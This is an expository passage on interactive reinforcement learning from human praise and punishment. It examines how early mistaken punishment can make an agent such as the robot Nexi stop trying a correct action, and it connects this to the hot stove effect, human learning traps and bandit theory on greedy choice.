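Of the 16 students who worked on *Super Mario*, which has over 100 billion state-action pairs, 13 wrote a similarity function that made learning worse overall. The programs with similarity functions were ahead of the ordinary learner in the first 400 of the 7,500 training games, but fell behind later. One would expect this from roughly correct generalisation, which helps while the program has learned little but gets in the way once finer distinctions matter. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the 45-minute limit, and an expert who spent about two and a half hours on his similarity function for the same game did get an improvement.

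It's hard to say how much of this applies to a live trainer. These programs played hundreds or thousands of games and had a reward available for whatever they tried. A person loses patience long before that, so a session with a trainer resembles the early part of the programs' training, when similarity helped most, but it also leaves much less time to correct a mistake that has spread.

### A robot with 360 states or 6,480

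*Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) varied how finely an agent distinguished its states while a live trainer taught it. The agent, a small humanoid robot called Nao, learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups, one for plain objects and one for patterned ones. It learned from the trainer's rewards with a lookup table, so feedback on one entry did not spread to others. When the robot distinguished its states less finely, more real situations shared each entry.

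In the coarse version, the robot's software counted distinctive points in the camera image and classed the object as patterned if there were more than 50. Together with the positions of the object and the robot's hands, this gave 360 states. Feedback on one patterned magnet applied to all patterned magnets. In the fine version, the software described the object by four rounded measurements, including smoothness and apparent size, which gave 6,480 states. The robot now treated a plain green magnet and a plain yellow one as different objects, so the trainer had to teach it about both.

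On average over three trials, the robot needed 135 actions and 18 minutes to learn the task with the coarse description, and 367 actions and 55 minutes with the fine one. The fine description had 18 times as many possible states, but training took about three times as long. The robot visited only a tiny part of the larger space, averaging 69 states against 22 in the smaller one. The number of states visited is probably a better guide to the trainer's workload than the number of possible states, since she only has to deal with those that come up. The rewards summed to −45 with the coarse description and −75 with the fine one, so the robot that generalised less also received more net punishment.

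Suay and Chernova also ran both versions with the trainer able to click on part of the scene to narrow down the robot's next action. This cut training time to 14 minutes with the coarse description and 31 with the fine one, and the sum of rewards became positive in both.

The experiment was small, and Suay, an expert, did all the training. The two versions also differed in more than the number of states. With the fine description, a slight shift in an object's position could change its state, and the robot went on taking random actions for 100 steps instead of 50. Some of the extra time may come from these differences.

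The coarse description also helped because it merged only objects that belonged in the same cup, which few tasks allow. When the trainer punished the robot for dropping one patterned magnet in the wrong cup, the punishment was right for every other patterned magnet too. With Nexi, no gap separates the angles at which driving forward is wrong from those at which it is right, so nothing would naturally stop a punishment from spreading from the first group to the second.

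## How early punishment can make an agent avoid an action and stall

When the trainer gives the robot Nexi a −1 for driving forward, Nexi may also predict less reward for driving forward in states where it is the right action. If Nexi soon drives forward in one of those states, the trainer presses +1 and the prediction recovers. If Nexi never drives forward there again, the prediction stays wrong. Training has *stalled* when an agent keeps avoiding an action it should take and so gets no feedback that could correct it.

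Knox and colleagues mention the danger in a single sentence, as their reason for pulling Nexi's predictions toward zero, and they don't argue for it. Spelled out for a TAMER agent, the argument needs five premises:

1. Early in training, a single label dominates the prediction for an action.
2. That prediction spreads to other states, including some where the action is right.
3. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction.
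4. An action that the agent doesn't take earns no feedback.
5. Where the punished action is right, some rival action keeps a higher prediction.

These premises form a loop. The low prediction keeps the agent from taking the action, and the prediction stays low because the agent doesn't take it. The loop breaks if any premise fails, and the premise about the rival is the easiest to challenge.

### Where the loop can break

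The effect of a single label depends on the learner. After a first label of −1, Nexi's nearest-neighbour model predicts −1 for that action, while a linear model with a step size of 0.2 moves the prediction only from 0 to −0.2. A greedy agent would still avoid the action, because greedy choice depends only on the order of the predictions, and −0.2 ranks below an untried action at 0. The smaller step does make the punishment easier to reverse, since one +1 would raise the prediction from −0.2 to 0.04, but the agent would have to take the action again first. Earlier praise helps more, because an action that has already earned a few +1s can receive a −1 and still have the highest prediction. The stalling argument therefore applies mainly to actions whose first signal is negative, and an untrained agent probably has many of those.

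Whether punishment spreads to other states depends on the learner's design. In a lookup table, a −1 changes the prediction only for the state in which the trainer gave it. If she was right to punish the action in that state, the agent is right to avoid it there, and it won't stall unless she later changes her mind. However, Nexi's trainer needed feedback to generalise across states.

A designer can also give up greedy choice and add exploration, which Nexi lacked.

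When the trainer has two buttons and judges what she sees, an action the agent never takes gets no feedback, almost by definition. But an agent can sometimes learn about an action without taking it. The Tetris agent's moves shared features, so feedback on one move could raise the predicted reward for a move it had never made. Nexi kept a separate model for each action, so feedback on one action could not change the prediction for another. A robot could also learn about an action before taking it if it announced the action and the trainer gave feedback then.

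### Punishing the rival

The main reply to the stall argument is Knox and Stone's defence of greedy choice, which holds that a good trainer punishes any action she doesn't want. If Nexi turns left when it should drive forward, the trainer presses −1 until turning left has a lower predicted reward than driving forward. On this view, a stall lasts only as long as the trainer tolerates what the robot does instead.

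Punishing the other actions is a good way to bring back an avoided one when the robot has few actions and an attentive trainer who knows which of them is right. Suppose driving forward has a value of −0.5 and the other three actions have a value of 0. The trainer has to punish all three before Nexi drives forward again, which takes only three presses. But *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* notes that after a bad action Nexi also loses considerable time getting back to where it was. The robot aimed to turn at 0.15 radians per second, so a single turn of 2.5 seconds can take it about 21 degrees off course. With dozens of actions instead of four, punishing the others one by one would take far longer.

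The reply fails if the trainer gives no feedback, which is most likely when the robot is standing still. "Stay" is one of Nexi's four actions, but a robot that stands still doesn't look as if it is making a mistake, because it might be waiting or have finished. The trainer's remote also had a safety button that switched learning off and made Nexi stand still. To end this kind of stall, the trainer has to see standing still as a choice and punish it.

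The trainer's silence won't get the agent moving again. Some TAMER agents learn nothing from a step without a signal, and others label the step 0. If "stay" has no label yet, its predicted reward is 0 either way. If it has been praised, zeros can pull its prediction down toward 0 but never below. The agent will therefore prefer "stay" to a punished action predicted at −0.5 for as long as the trainer is silent. Nexi could in principle get stuck this way without any punishment, because it picked its first action at random and repeated it until it received feedback. That action would be "stay" one time in four.

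A bored trainer is more likely to give no feedback. In their 2009 position paper, Knox and colleagues observe that trainers usually accept any of several policies as good enough, and that the range they accept may widen when they get bored. A trainer who accepts a worse policy has no reason to press −1 in response to it.

The trainer may even reward the competing action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog and found that the trainers tended to reward a mediocre first step if the dog had behaved worse before. Someone who has watched Nexi turn away from the object several times might well press +1 when it merely stands still. That would be a sensible way to encourage progress, but it leads the learner to predict a positive reward for standing still, and the trainer will later have to bring that prediction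 down.

Punishing the competing action can also cause problems. "Stay" is wrong while the object is 2 metres away but right once Nexi has reached it. If the −1 for staying generalises to the place where Nexi should stop, the trainer has made Nexi more willing to take the action it was avoiding, but less willing to stay when it should.

### Five behaviours and one trainer

The best-known case of the worry about early punishment affecting a design is a study that trained a real robot, Nexi. Knox and colleagues describe the study as the first to teach a robot purely through free-form human reward. Suay and Chernova had also trained a robot by reward, but their trainer followed a predetermined rule, giving positive reward for desired actions and negative reward for all others.

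Knox and his co-authors kept the robot's two state features and four actions the same throughout, to show that a trainer could teach quite different behaviours by changing only the feedback and the way she moved the object. They chose five:

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to face the object, drive up to it and stop close in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
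| Keep conversational distance | Go to the object but stop about 2 feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object, then stop; never drive forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stand still while the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side; never drive forward | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away; stand still if the object is anywhere else | 7.3 | 16.4 |

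In magnetic control, Nexi should drive forward when the object is near the centre of its back, turn right when the object is behind its left shoulder, and turn left when the object is behind its right shoulder. Active training time excludes periods when the trainer had switched learning off, for example to watch what the robot had learned so far.

"Go to" took 2.9 to 5.8 times as much active training as the other behaviours. This difference is weak evidence about the learning algorithm because the tasks and training conditions differed. Knox trained "go to" with half a day less practice and before he had an alarm for lost tracking, and he later switched to a training strategy that the researchers call "anecdotally superior".

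Knox, the study's first author, did all the training. MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, a short description of the project, presents the system as a way for non-technical users to train a robot, but the five sessions can't show how such users would fare. Knox knew that the robot chose greedily and that "stay" was an action like any other, so he was among the people least likely to leave a stalled robot standing there.

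### How Nexi predicted reward

To predict the reward for an action, Nexi's model looks up the past samples of that action and averages the labels of the $k$ nearest ones. If the action has $n$ samples, $k$ is the square root of $n$, rounded down. Before averaging, the model multiplies each label $\hat{h}_i$ by a factor that depends on its distance $d_i$ from the current state:

$$\hat{R}_H(s,a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat{h}_i\,\max\!\left(1-\frac{d_i}{2},\ \frac{1}{1+5d_i}\right),\qquad k=\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor$$

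An action without samples has a prediction of 0.

When an action has one to three samples, $k$ is 1, so a single label decides the prediction in any given state. The model averages two labels once there are four samples, and three once there are nine. Knox and colleagues let $k$ grow partly so that one mistaken press would not make the robot behave erratically. The stall argument depends on the lack of this protection during an action's first three samples.

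Knox and colleagues introduced this factor to counter the effect of early punishment. It is a form of *shrinkage*, which means pulling a prediction toward zero when its evidence is scarce or comes from distant states. Nexi's version depends only on distance. A label from the current state counts in full, one at a distance of 0.5 counts for 75%, and one at a distance of 1 counts for 50%.

These distances have no unit because the model rescales each feature, so that its lowest value in the training samples becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, before taking the straight-line distance. Two states within the range of the samples are at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. The second term in the formula exceeds the first only beyond a distance of 1.8, so it matters only for states well outside that range. Within the range, a label keeps at least 29% of its value.

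Because repeated presses add up, the label can be much larger than 1 in magnitude. The maps of Nexi's finished reward models use colour scales from −5 to 5 for four of the behaviours and from −3 to 3 for the other. These accumulated labels may be what the researchers meant by "highly negative rewards", even though the worst single press on the remote was −1.

If several actions share the highest prediction, Nexi repeats its previous action. This rule was meant to reduce switches between actions, because their unclear timing could lead Nexi to attribute feedback to the wrong action.

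### A stall worked through

In a simplified example of "go to", each action has one sample, labelled −1, and the object's angle is the only dimension because its distance is ignored. So far the object has always been on Nexi's left, at angles from 0 degrees (straight ahead) to 180 degrees (directly behind). The trainer punished driving forward when the object was directly behind, turning left when it was straight ahead, turning right when it was 36 degrees to the left, and standing still when it was 54 degrees to the left. All four punishments were correct. Now the object is straight ahead and Nexi should drive forward.

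| Action | Angle at which the trainer punished it | Prediction without shrinkage | Prediction with shrinkage | With shrinkage, if "stay" has no label yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 180° | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Turn left | 0° | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Turn right | 36° | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay | 54° | −1 | −0.85 | 0 |

Without shrinkage, the predicted reward for every action is −1 in every state, because each action has only one sample, labelled −1, which is always the nearest. All four actions tie, so Nexi repeats its last one. If that was "stay", another −1 changes nothing, since the prediction for "stay" is already −1. Punishing Nexi for standing still, which is the main reply to the argument, therefore doesn't work here unless the trainer presses twice during one time step, which makes a label of −2 and puts "stay" below the other three.

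With shrinkage, the predicted reward for driving forward is −0.5, because its punishment came from a state at distance 1. The evidence against the other actions comes from states closer to this one, so their predictions are lower. Nexi drives forward, the trainer presses +1, and the stall ends almost as soon as it starts.

A careful trainer will rarely punish all four actions and praise none, because at least one action is right in any state. Usually some other action has no label yet or has earned a +1. In the last column of the table, "stay" has no label, and its prediction of 0 is higher than the −0.5 for driving forward, so Nexi stands still in front of the object it should drive to. Moving the object doesn't help, because the shrinkage factor is always positive. It can bring a negative prediction closer to zero but can't make it zero, so in every state the prediction for driving forward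 is lower than that of any action at 0.

Shrinkage makes it much easier for the trainer to end the stall. A single −1 for standing still lowers its predicted reward to −1, which makes driving forward, at −0.5, the best action. Without shrinkage, the same punishment would only have produced the four-way tie, and Nexi would have stayed where it was. Shrinkage helps because an action punished far away keeps a higher prediction than one punished here. But shrinkage alone won't get the robot moving if the trainer gives no feedback.

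A larger original punishment also makes the stall harder to break. If the trainer had pressed −1 five times during the step in which Nexi drove forward, the label would be −5 and the shrunken prediction −2.5. To get "stay" below −2.5, she would then need to press −1 three times in one time step instead of once.

An old punishment can also grow stronger without any new feedback on the action. Suppose the trainer carries the object round Nexi's right side as well, so that the angles in the samples span 360 degrees instead of 180. If the model rescales by the samples of all actions together, as Knox and colleagues seem to describe, the distance between "straight ahead" and "directly behind" drops from 1 to 0.5. The prediction for driving forward in the unchanged state then falls from −0.5 to −0.75. Shrinkage is therefore strongest while the robot has seen little of the room, which suits its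 purpose of limiting early punishment. But if Nexi still hasn't retried an action by the time it has seen more of the room, the action's predicted reward is lower than it was before.

### Correct avoidance and misattributed feedback

An agent that doesn't take an action may have stalled, or it may be correctly avoiding that action. In "look away" and "toy tantrum", Nexi should never drive forward, so a model that predicts negative reward for driving forward in every state produces the behaviour the trainer wants. In "go to", the same model would prevent the robot from doing the task. We can't tell a stall from correct avoidance by inspecting the predictions unless we also know whether the trainer would punish or praise the action if the robot took it now.

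Misattributed feedback is harder to separate from a stall, because it can cause one. Suppose Nexi last recorded the object 2 metres straight ahead, and the trainer then carries it out of the cameras' range and stands behind the robot. Nexi drives forward, towards the recorded position. The trainer sees it driving away from the object and presses −1. The model now has a −1 for driving forward when the object is straight ahead, although that is the correct action in that state. Shrinkage doesn't reduce the label's effect there, because the label's distance is 0.

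In the worked example, by contrast, every label was correct for its own state, and the error came from applying one of them in a different state. A single correct +1 for the action the robot has stopped trying could be enough to fix this, provided something gets the robot to take that action. When the robot and the trainer have different information about the object, more feedback may only add more wrong labels, so the designer has to fix the mismatch first.

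A record of the samples would help distinguish a pure stall from misattribution. In a pure stall, the avoided action has a few old samples, all from states where it was wrong, and no newer ones. If misattribution is the problem, the record should contain labels that contradict what the trainer wanted in the recorded state, and such labels may keep appearing.

### What happened in the failed sessions

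Knox and colleagues blame nearly all the failed sessions on mismatches between what the trainer saw and what the robot, Nexi, acted on, most often because the cameras had lost the object. These mismatches are a form of misattribution. The researchers report no session that failed because Nexi stopped trying an action after early punishment.

The order of the sessions fits Knox and colleagues' account fairly well. The University of Texas at Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists eight recordings in chronological order: a success with "go to", three failures with magnetic control, and then successes with conversational distance, look away, magnetic control and toy tantrum. Knox and colleagues say the last four successes came after they had added the alarm. The later success with magnetic control took 7.3 minutes of active training, which suggests that the three failures weren't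 due to a stall. A stall is still plausible, because magnetic control requires driving forward only when the object is near the centre of the robot's back, and a trainer will have many occasions to punish driving forward elsewhere first. On the day of the recordings, the team adjusted the lengths of the actions, their effects, and the way the robot's information reached the trainer. They don't list shrinkage among these changes, so nothing suggests that they added it in response to a stall they had just seen.

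"Nearly all" allows for an exception, and a wrong label could have stalled the robot in one of the failed sessions that Knox and colleagues attribute to lost tracking. The published account has too little detail to rule this out. More importantly, they report no sessions without shrinkage. The five successes show that one expert could train a robot that had the adjustment, but not that he would have failed, or even needed more time, without it. To find out, someone would have to train the robot repeatedly with and without shrinkage, preferably using several trainers who don't know which version they have, and count how often an action disappears after its first punishment.

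MacGlashan and colleagues unintentionally came closer to testing this when they compared TAMER with their own algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Their version of TAMER used a linear reward model instead of the nearest neighbours and distance-based shrinkage used on Nexi. It learned three simple behaviours, such as following a ball, but failed at two that the trainer tried to build up from parts. They report that it kept forgetting earlier decisions after learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat feedback. They don't mention the robot avoiding an action because of early punishment, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the trainer was again a co-author and the comparison was qualitative.

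In one constructed case, praise caused TAMER to consistently abandon a correct action. The trainer first rewarded the TurtleBot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it moved forward. The earlier burst of rewards had set a high prediction for staying still. TAMER treated the single +1 as a new sample of the reward to expect, which lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. For example, if the predictions had been 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, a +1 for staying still would have counted as evidence that 5 was too high. An agent that learns to predict the size of the reward can therefore drop a correct action without ever being punished for it.

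## Why a wrongly punished action is seldom tried again

A person or robot that gets feedback only on the options it chooses can drop a good one by mistake and never find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

### Overestimates correct themselves

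When a learner underestimates an option, it stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low. Overestimates tend to be corrected, because the learner keeps choosing the option and the disappointing results bring the estimate down. Most of the errors that remain are therefore underestimates. Denrell and March showed that this works against risky and novel options in particular, and they offered it as an explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. A risky option can be good on average but give bad results at first, and the learner may then never try it again.

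The bias is weaker in learners that adapt slowly or imprecisely, but these learners also take longer to abandon options that really are bad. A trainer would notice this quickly, because such a robot responds weakly to every −1, whether mistaken or deserved.

A learner can come to undervalue an option even if it only chooses it less often after a poor start. Denrell (2020) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where an option's rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and one more if it isn't. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. Across many such learners, the mean final estimate is −0.14 instead of 0, and about 59% of them end up with a negative estimate.

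This happens even though each learner does nothing but take a plain average. If the first two samples average +1, ten more samples dilute them, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, the single extra sample leaves it at −2/3. For $k$ first samples, followed by $h$ more after a positive start or $l$ more after a negative one, the expected final average is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

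where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias grows with σ, so erratic feedback makes it worse.

Denrell proved that the bias appears for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better start always leads to more samples. It also appears if the learner gives recent payoffs more weight, as TAMER's linear model does with its constant step size. A perfect Bayesian learner does better because it allows for the size of its sample. The beliefs of many such learners are correct on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of the learners still underestimate the option. An agent that occasionally retries a punished action will therefore tend to undervalue it for a while. If the retries continue, an agent that averages its feedback will eventually learn the action's correct value, though the session may end first.

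### How often a greedy learner loses a good action

A small example shows how much a trainer's occasional mistakes can harm a learner that completely stops trying an action. Suppose an action is right, and the trainer gives it +1 with probability $p$ and a mistaken −1 otherwise. The only alternative is worth 0. The agent averages the signals for the action and takes it as long as the average is at least 0, so it also takes the action when the two options tie.

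The average is negative exactly when the sum of the signals is negative, so it is enough to follow the sum. The sum starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on each trial, which makes it a *random walk*. When it first reaches −1, the agent switches to the alternative. The abandoned action receives no more signals, so its sum stays at −1.

Let $q$ be the probability that this ever happens. The first signal is −1 with probability $1-p$, and the action is lost at once. With probability $p$ the sum rises to +1 instead. To reach −1 from there, it has to fall from +1 to 0 and then from 0 to −1. Each of these falls is the original problem again, with probability $q$, so

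$$q = (1-p) + p\,q^2$$

The solutions are $q=1$ and $q=(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is above one half, the sum drifts upward and may never come back down, so $q$ must be less than 1 and the agent abandons the action with probability $(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is one half or less, the agent is certain to abandon it.

| Probability of a correct +1 | True average reward | Lost on the first trial | Lost eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
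| 0.95 | 0.9 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 30% | 42.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 40% | 66.7% |

With a trainer who is right 80% of the time, one agent in four permanently gives up an action worth 0.6 in favour of one worth 0. Of those 25 percentage points, 20 fall on the first trial, 3.2 on the third, 1.0 on the fifth and only about 0.8 on all later trials together. (The sum can't reach −1 after an even number of trials.)

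The trainer is equally unreliable throughout, but her early mistakes matter most because the agent has no earlier praise to offset them. Once the sum has reached $s$, it has to fall $s+1$ steps to drop below zero, which happens with probability $q^{s+1}$. For $p=0.8$, a single +1 on the first trial cuts this risk from 25% to 6.25%, and three in a row cut it to 0.4%.

Mistaken praise does far less harm than mistaken punishment. If the trainer praises a wrong action 20% of the time, the sum drifts downward, so the agent is certain to drop the action, after 1.7 trials on average.

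The 25% figure depends on averaging. A model with a constant step size gives old praise less and less weight, so a good start protects an action only for a time. With a step size of 0.2, four punishments in a row lower even a prediction of +1 to −0.18. A trainer who errs 20% of the time takes 780 trials on average to make four mistakes in a row, and other sequences can bring the prediction below 0 sooner. If training never ends, the agent is certain to abandon the action eventually. In a short session, mistakes in the first few signals are still the main danger.

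### When states share an estimate

Suppose the same action is right in 100 identical states and the trainer is again right 80% of the time. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, it will eventually lose the action in about 25 of them, usually between 16 and 34. If all the states share one estimate, there is a 25% chance that the agent loses the action in all 100 and a 75% chance that it loses it in none. The expected share of lost states is 25% either way, but with a shared estimate the losses all occur together.

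If the states aren't identical, sharing an estimate between them can cause avoidance even when the trainer makes no mistakes. If an action is good in one state and bad in another, the trainer always presses +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and both signals go into the same estimate. The sum is the same random walk as before, with $p$ replaced by the share of trials that fall in the good state. If that share is 80% and the states come up at random, the agent has a 25% chance of abandoning the action in both states. If the two states are equally common, it is certain to abandon the action. If the session opens in the bad state, the first signal is a correct −1, and the agent never tries the action in the good state.

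An agent that could tell the two states apart would avoid this problem. A designer can give it a feature that distinguishes them, but learners don't always use the relevant information they are given.

### Learning traps in people

Psychologists have tested this with a game in which the player is a beekeeper who visits one hive at a time and decides whether to harvest honey. In the version used in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), the bees differed in four features, such as stripes or spots and two legs or six. Only two of the features mattered. The quarter of bees with one particular combination of these two were dangerous, and the rest were friendly. Harvesting from friendly bees earned the player 2 cents, and harvesting from dangerous ones cost 10. Some players saw a result only when they harvested, while others also learned what they would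 have got from the hives they avoided.

Suppose the dangerous bees are striped and have six legs. A player who notices that striped bees sometimes sting may start to avoid them all, including the friendly ones with two legs. Striped bees cost 4 cents each on average, so avoiding them is the best policy for someone who looks only at the stripes. But avoiding them also keeps her from discovering that the legs matter. Every result in the game is accurate, unlike the mistaken punishments in the random walk.

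After 64 rounds, the 101 participants took a test without feedback. Those who had seen results only for the hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those with full feedback. They also overestimated the share of dangerous hives, putting it at 35.8% on average, compared with 28.2% in the other group and a true figure of 25%. Only 22.9% picked out the right two features, compared with 40.4% of those with full feedback, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the points they earned, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested almost everything.

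Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found the same trap in further experiments, even with several interventions that they had expected to help. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reported that fewer than 25% of the participants who got feedback only when they approached learned the two-feature rule, while most of those with full feedback did. The share was higher in a version with three features instead of four. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, found that 48% of 75 participants in that version followed the two-feature rule in the last block, and 21.3% followed a one-feature rule.

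In 2015, Rich and Gureckis used a computer model of how people learn categories to test whether the trap comes simply from having less feedback. A simulated player that received feedback only when it approached a bee fell into the trap. Another received feedback equally often but on randomly chosen bees, and developed no lasting bias. The first player was trapped because its own choices decided which bees it learned about. The trap also disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from shifting its attention between features, though the model then took longer to learn which bees to avoid.

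Liu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to each participant. Those who paid much more attention to one of the two relevant features than to the other, especially early in the game, were more likely to end up with a one-feature rule. But the researchers inferred attention from the same choices that determined who counted as trapped, so the two measures aren't independent.

#### Losses, children and other players

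Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs, so that a quarter of the bees earned players 3 points and the rest lost them 1. Far more players who got feedback only on approach then learned the two-feature rule. Li and colleagues think frequent losses made people pay closer attention. The hot stove effect predicts the same result without any change in attention. Under the reversed payoffs, a player with a one-feature rule wrongly harvests some bad hives instead of wrongly avoiding good ones, so she keeps getting feedback that can correct her.

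Young children seem to avoid the trap by trying more things. In a similar game with wooden blocks, *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) found that 70% of 4- to 7-year-olds followed the two-feature rule at the test, against 10% of adults. This comparison favours the children, because they had memory aids and because it leaves out 31 other children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. A later experiment treated both ages alike, and the children still explored more and learned better. Like the adults, they expected an untried block to lose them points, but they were more willing to try it. Exploring did lose them points. In the first comparison, the children finished with slightly fewer than the adults (9.4 against 9.6) despite knowing the rule better.

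When Liquin and Gopnik showed adults the kind of evidence that children had gathered, and showed children the kind that adults had gathered, each group learned like the other. The difference between children and adults therefore seems to lie mostly in what they try, and much less in how they reason about the results.

An adult who is already trapped rarely gets out by practice alone. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which fewer than 5% of trapped players escaped during long further play. In the paper's first experiment, players watched which hives another player harvested, without seeing the results. Nearly 40% of the trapped players who watched someone use the correct rule had learned it by the end. Of those who watched someone use the same wrong rule they were using, 93.3% kept it. In a second experiment, trapped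 players watched someone use the other one-feature rule, which was just as wrong, and about 30% still found the correct one. Copying can't explain that, because nobody had shown them the correct rule. Watching someone harvest the hives they had been avoiding apparently led them to try those hives themselves and learn from the results.

### What bandit theory proves about greedy choice

Computer scientists study the same problem as the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Its *regret* is the total reward it has lost compared with always picking the best arm. If regret grows in proportion to time, researchers call it linear and say the learner has failed. If it grows more slowly, the loss per round shrinks toward zero. In the random walk with $p=0.8$, a quarter of the agents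 lose 0.6 on every trial forever, so the average loss stays near 0.15 per trial and regret is linear. Greedy choice therefore fails by this standard, even though three in four greedy learners do perfectly well.

Researchers had long believed that greedy choice fails, but mostly had special cases as evidence. In the standard example, the learner starts with one sample of each arm. If the best arm happens to give 0 and another gives 1, the learner never tries the best arm again. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first general proof of this failure, for arms that carry no information about each other. They showed that taking more initial samples doesn't remove the problem. Deliberately pessimistic learners fail in much the same way, but making even a small fraction of the choices optimistic helps a great deal.

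Arms often do carry information about each other, as the moves in Tetris did. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when that information is enough to free a stuck learner. Suppose arm A is worth 0.6 on average and arm B 0.2, and the learner is stuck on B. If it knows that the two values add up to 0.8, then once it learns that B is worth 0.2, it can infer that A is better and switch. If A could be worth anything, the learner's experience with B is equally consistent with A being worth 0.1. Slivkins and colleagues call that possibility a *decoy*, meaning a possible world in which the arm the learner is stuck on has its true value but is the best one available. A problem without decoys is *self-identifiable*, which means that knowing the true value of any inferior arm is enough to recognise it as inferior.

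Slivkins and colleagues' main theorem is that greedy choice has sublinear regret from any starting data if and only if the problem is self-identifiable. If it isn't, some starting data give the learner a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck for ever. The theorem assumes that the learner knows a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one, and always acts on the function that best fits its data by least squares. The noise must be independent from round to round and, in the basic version, normally distributed with variance 1. For infinite lists, they prove a weaker version that leaves some cases undecided.

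Shared features don't guarantee that a learner finds the best arm. Suppose each arm sets two features to +1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.2. The best arm is (+1, +1), worth 0.7. A learner stuck on (+1, −1) earns 0.3, and would earn the same if the weights were 0.1 and −0.2. With those weights (+1, −1) would be the best arm, so it is a decoy. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all linear bandits have decoys, as do almost all problems where the reward is a polynomial or where the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards.

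A learner is less likely to stall if the situation, which bandit researchers call the context, changes from round to round, as a robot's state does. In a linear contextual bandit, each action has a list of features that depends on the context, and one set of weights turns the features into rewards. If the features vary enough, the learner can work out all the weights from the actions it takes, including the weights it needs to value the actions it avoids. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoys exist in this case, and that even small variations in the features are enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) contains a related proof that greedy choice is asymptotically optimal with two actions and sufficiently diverse contexts. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) goes further and shows that, under such diversity, greedy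 choice nearly matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve.

The Tetris agent resembles this favourable case because it used one set of weights for all moves and met a new board at every step. This may partly explain why it could learn without exploring. The theory is less encouraging for a learner that assumes only that nearby states have similar rewards, which is roughly the idea behind nearest-neighbour models such as Nexi's. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all contextual problems of that kind, because experience in one region gives little information about distant ones.

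A group can also abandon the better action despite a little self-interested exploration. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied a series of users who each make a fixed number of choices and explore only as far as it benefits them within those choices. Each user sees everything that earlier users experienced. With two unrelated arms and a small cost for each try, the group still has a positive probability of giving up on the better arm, however many choices each user gets.

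### Where a live trainer departs from the theory

Mistakes are independent in both the random walk and the bandit proofs, but a trainer's mistakes often share a cause. If the cameras have lost the object, she may press −1 for the same correct action several times before anyone notices. Three early +1s reduce the risk of losing the action to 0.4% only if later mistakes are independent, and one period of bad tracking can cancel all three.

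A bandit also gives a reward on every trial, while a trainer is often silent. Silence alone has little effect on the random walk, because a trial without a signal leaves the sum unchanged. Silence does harm if the trainer withholds praise more often than punishment. Suppose she would have praised the action on 80% of trials but leaves out half of that praise, and still presses −1 by mistake on the other 20%. The probability of losing the action is the rate of −1s divided by the rate of +1s, so it doubles from 25% to 50%, although she makes no more mistakes than before.

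The theorems also assume that each action has a fixed average reward in each context. This assumption fails if a trainer raises her standards as the agent improves. Even with a consistent trainer, the theorems apply only if the learner's set of possible reward functions includes hers, which may not have been true of the linear model in Tetris.

Unlike in a contextual bandit, the robot's actions affect which situations it meets next. If it won't drive forward, it stays far from the object, so it also misses the varied states that might have corrected its model. The trainer can partly make up for this by carrying the object to new places.

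The trainer can also punish the alternative action, whose value stays at 0 in the random walk. If she mistakenly gives the right action −1 on the first trial and then gives the alternative −1, the two are tied, and the agent tries the right action again because ties favour it. The 25% risk of permanent loss therefore applies only if she never punishes the alternative.

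## How people actually give praise and punishment

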